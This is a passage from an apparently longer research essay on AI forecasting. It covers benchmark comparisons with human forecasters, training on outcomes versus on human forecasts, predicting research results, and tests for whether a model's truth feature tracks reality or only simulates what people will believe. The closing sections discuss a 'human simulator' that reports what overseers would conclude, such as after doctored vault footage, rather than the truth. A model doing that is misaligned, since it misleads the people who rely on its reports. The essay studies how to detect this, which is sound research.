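This is higher than the correlation that Spiro found, but real forecasters have some skill, which reduces the effect. For example, two forecasters might be well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their probabilities imply, and each have a Brier score of 0.16, about what Claude scored in Spiro's study. If 40% of events happen and the two forecasts are related only because both track the outcome, their errors still correlate at 0.67. On these assumptions, 0.77 is only slightly higher than the correlation expected without any shared mistakes.

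A better method is to correlate the forecasts themselves, separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The outcome is then the same for every question in a group, so it can't create a correlation. Forecasts might still correlate because the forecasters rely on the same evidence, so a correlation would not prove that they share a misconception.

Spiro also compared the models' average errors with those of the Metaculus community. The comparison covers five categories, with human forecasts on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

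| Category | Human-forecast questions | Models' average error | People's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +0.074 | +0.068 |
| Health | 34 | +0.121 | −0.016 |
| Society | 31 | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Technology | 16 | +0.249 | +0.250 |

The two columns of errors correlate at 0.87 (p = 0.053), which Spiro interprets as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training text. But the correlation is based on only five data points, and it falls to 0.55 without technology, which has just 16 questions. It is −0.28 for questions that resolved later.

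The models' and people's average errors are also calculated from the same outcomes. In a category with 16 questions, the proportion of events that happen can easily be 12 percentage points too high or too low by chance, which shifts both averages in the same direction. It's plausible that models inherit human forecasting biases, but this comparison is very weak evidence that they do. Spiro also calls it suggestive rather than conclusive.

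### AI forecasters in late 2026

In Spiro's study, people were far more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. Since then, specialised AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute gives the same caveat.

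Live contests avoid that problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that in another contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025.

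AI forecasters can be as accurate as people without being independent of them. On half of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters see a prediction market's price, which reflects the combined forecast of the people betting there. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who submitted this price unchanged would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index for these questions. About three-quarters of the leaderboard scored no better. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely more than the 50 they would get for always answering 50%.

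A candidate that only repeated human opinion would therefore have outranked most of the AI systems on these questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) instead proposes measuring how much a system improves on the human forecast. By that standard, Dominus found 442 of 527 entries significantly worse than the price and, after correcting for the number of tests, none demonstrably better.

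Another approach is to combine a model's forecast with the market price and check whether the combination is more accurate than either alone. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), it was more accurate on a set of actively traded markets, with about a third of the weight on the model. This is good evidence that the model's forecasts contained information the price lacked, even though the price was more accurate than the model. However, a company preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reports that general-purpose models add almost nothing to the price, while superforecasters add considerably more.

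### Training on outcomes or on human forecasts

Developers can train a forecaster on outcomes or on human forecasts of them. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, chose human forecasts because outcomes are noisy. The best forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but after a six comes up, a model that gave it a probability of 1 gets the best score. Levy therefore rewarded small models for matching market prices on 512 questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A feature that perfectly tracked human beliefs would get the best possible score on that test.

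Training on outcomes works despite the noise. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions created from news articles:

1. The model sees only news from before a cutoff date and makes four forecasts for each question.
2. A second model reads later news to determine what happened.
3. Training makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

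Training on outcomes lowered the model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. A model about seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model reduced its score only to 0.239, so resampling helped much less than training. The second step reintroduces some human belief, because a mistake that every newspaper printed would count as the truth.

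These events had already happened by the time of training. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version that stores forecasts, waits for the events and then updates the model.

Training on outcomes can also make a model differ from other models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model on about 10,000 resolved questions. Training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best combination of five forecasts from several models included two from this model, because it was accurate and unlike the rest. Mantic did not measure how similar the model's forecasts were to people's.

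In principle, training on outcomes should also make a model less likely to repeat human mistakes. Suppose people give a probability of 0.9 to a type of event that happens only 60% of the time. Training on human forecasts moves a model towards 0.9, while training on outcomes moves it towards 0.6. Going from 0.9 to 0.6 improves the expected Brier score on these questions by 0.3² = 0.09. But if only one question in a hundred is of this type, the average score improves by just 0.0009, so a model could become much more accurate overall and still make this mistake.

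In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small model trained on outcomes slightly outperformed much larger ones. Its advantage was mostly on 104 questions with market prices between 0.30 and 0.70, where people were undecided. Like Burns's confidence test, this result doesn't show what happens when people are confidently wrong.

None of these studies appears to report how outcome training changes f. Researchers could measure the change by taking events that people gave at least a 90% chance and separating those that happened from those that didn't. If training lowers a model's confidence in the events that didn't happen, but not in those that did, it has reduced the model's dependence on human expectations.

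### Predicting research results

Research results are a better test of independence than political events, because experts often have strong expectations and an instrument or a program records the outcome. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas for solving an AI research problem and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 did little better than guessing. After it was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and given a tool that searched for older papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

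On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, and the interval for the system's score runs from 50% to 77%. The system also scored 63.6% in a test based on 35 unpublished ideas, whose results could not have appeared in its training text.

The most relevant test used pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had performed worse. The complexity often misled the human experts but not the trained system. This result is one of the few direct signs that a model trained on outcomes can avoid a mistake experts tend to make, although it covers only one bias in one field. In BrainBench, the experts were mostly uncertain rather than misled.

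Results in the natural sciences are less encouraging. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked general-purpose models to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, and experts' accuracy was about 20%. The models and the experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, so their ratings didn't help identify which predictions to trust.

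Training on outcomes may improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news. Its calibration improved on forecasts, and also on tests of general facts and graduate-level science that don't involve forecasting.

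### From resolvable to unresolvable questions

The facts and science questions in those tests have known answers. The aim is to trust a candidate on questions whose answers nobody will learn, and a candidate that does well on other questions may not do well on these.

Accuracy can drop even from one kind of forecast to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The article also reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI then solved one. Forecasts of 5% should sometimes come true, but the article says that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year,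 despite their excellent records on other subjects.

Sources can also have similar track records but disagree about the distant future. In a 2022 tournament, subject experts typically gave about a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters about 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, so those outcomes gave no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

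The human simulator, which predicts what people will conclude, is a harder problem. If someone later opens the diamond's vault and finds it empty, people learn that the diamond is gone, so the simulator could have made the same forecast as an honest reporter. The two score the same wherever people end up well informed, so testing them on more such outcomes would not distinguish them.

Resolved outcomes can thus rule out a feature that tracks what people believe at the time of the prediction, but not one that tracks what they will eventually believe. That would still be a big improvement, because a feature that tracks eventual beliefs would have labeled the aether theory false in 1882. But for a private conversation in 1650, it would match whatever account historians eventually settle on, even if that account is wrong.

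To distinguish a feature that tracks the truth from one that simulates human beliefs, researchers need cases where people stay misinformed but a reliable record exists. They could show a panel doctored footage of the vault, hide a weight sensor's reading from the panel, and test whether the candidate feature indicates that the diamond is still there. A feature that tracks the truth would match the sensor, while one that simulates the panel would match the footage. This test would not rule out a feature that predicts what the researchers believe, since they can read the sensor.

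Historical-text models would let researchers test transfer without a long wait. Researchers could take several candidate truth features from talkie, whose training text is meant to stop at the end of 1930, and score them on harvests, elections and measurements from the next few years. They could then test the same candidates on beliefs that scientists abandoned much later, such as the belief that continents don't move. If the candidates that predicted events best also had the lowest f on those beliefs, that would be evidence that success on resolvable questions carries over to questions that people of the time could not settle. The researchers would first have to remove the later text that leaked into talkie's training data, because a candidate could otherwise score well by drawing on an account of the 1936 election instead of predicting the result.
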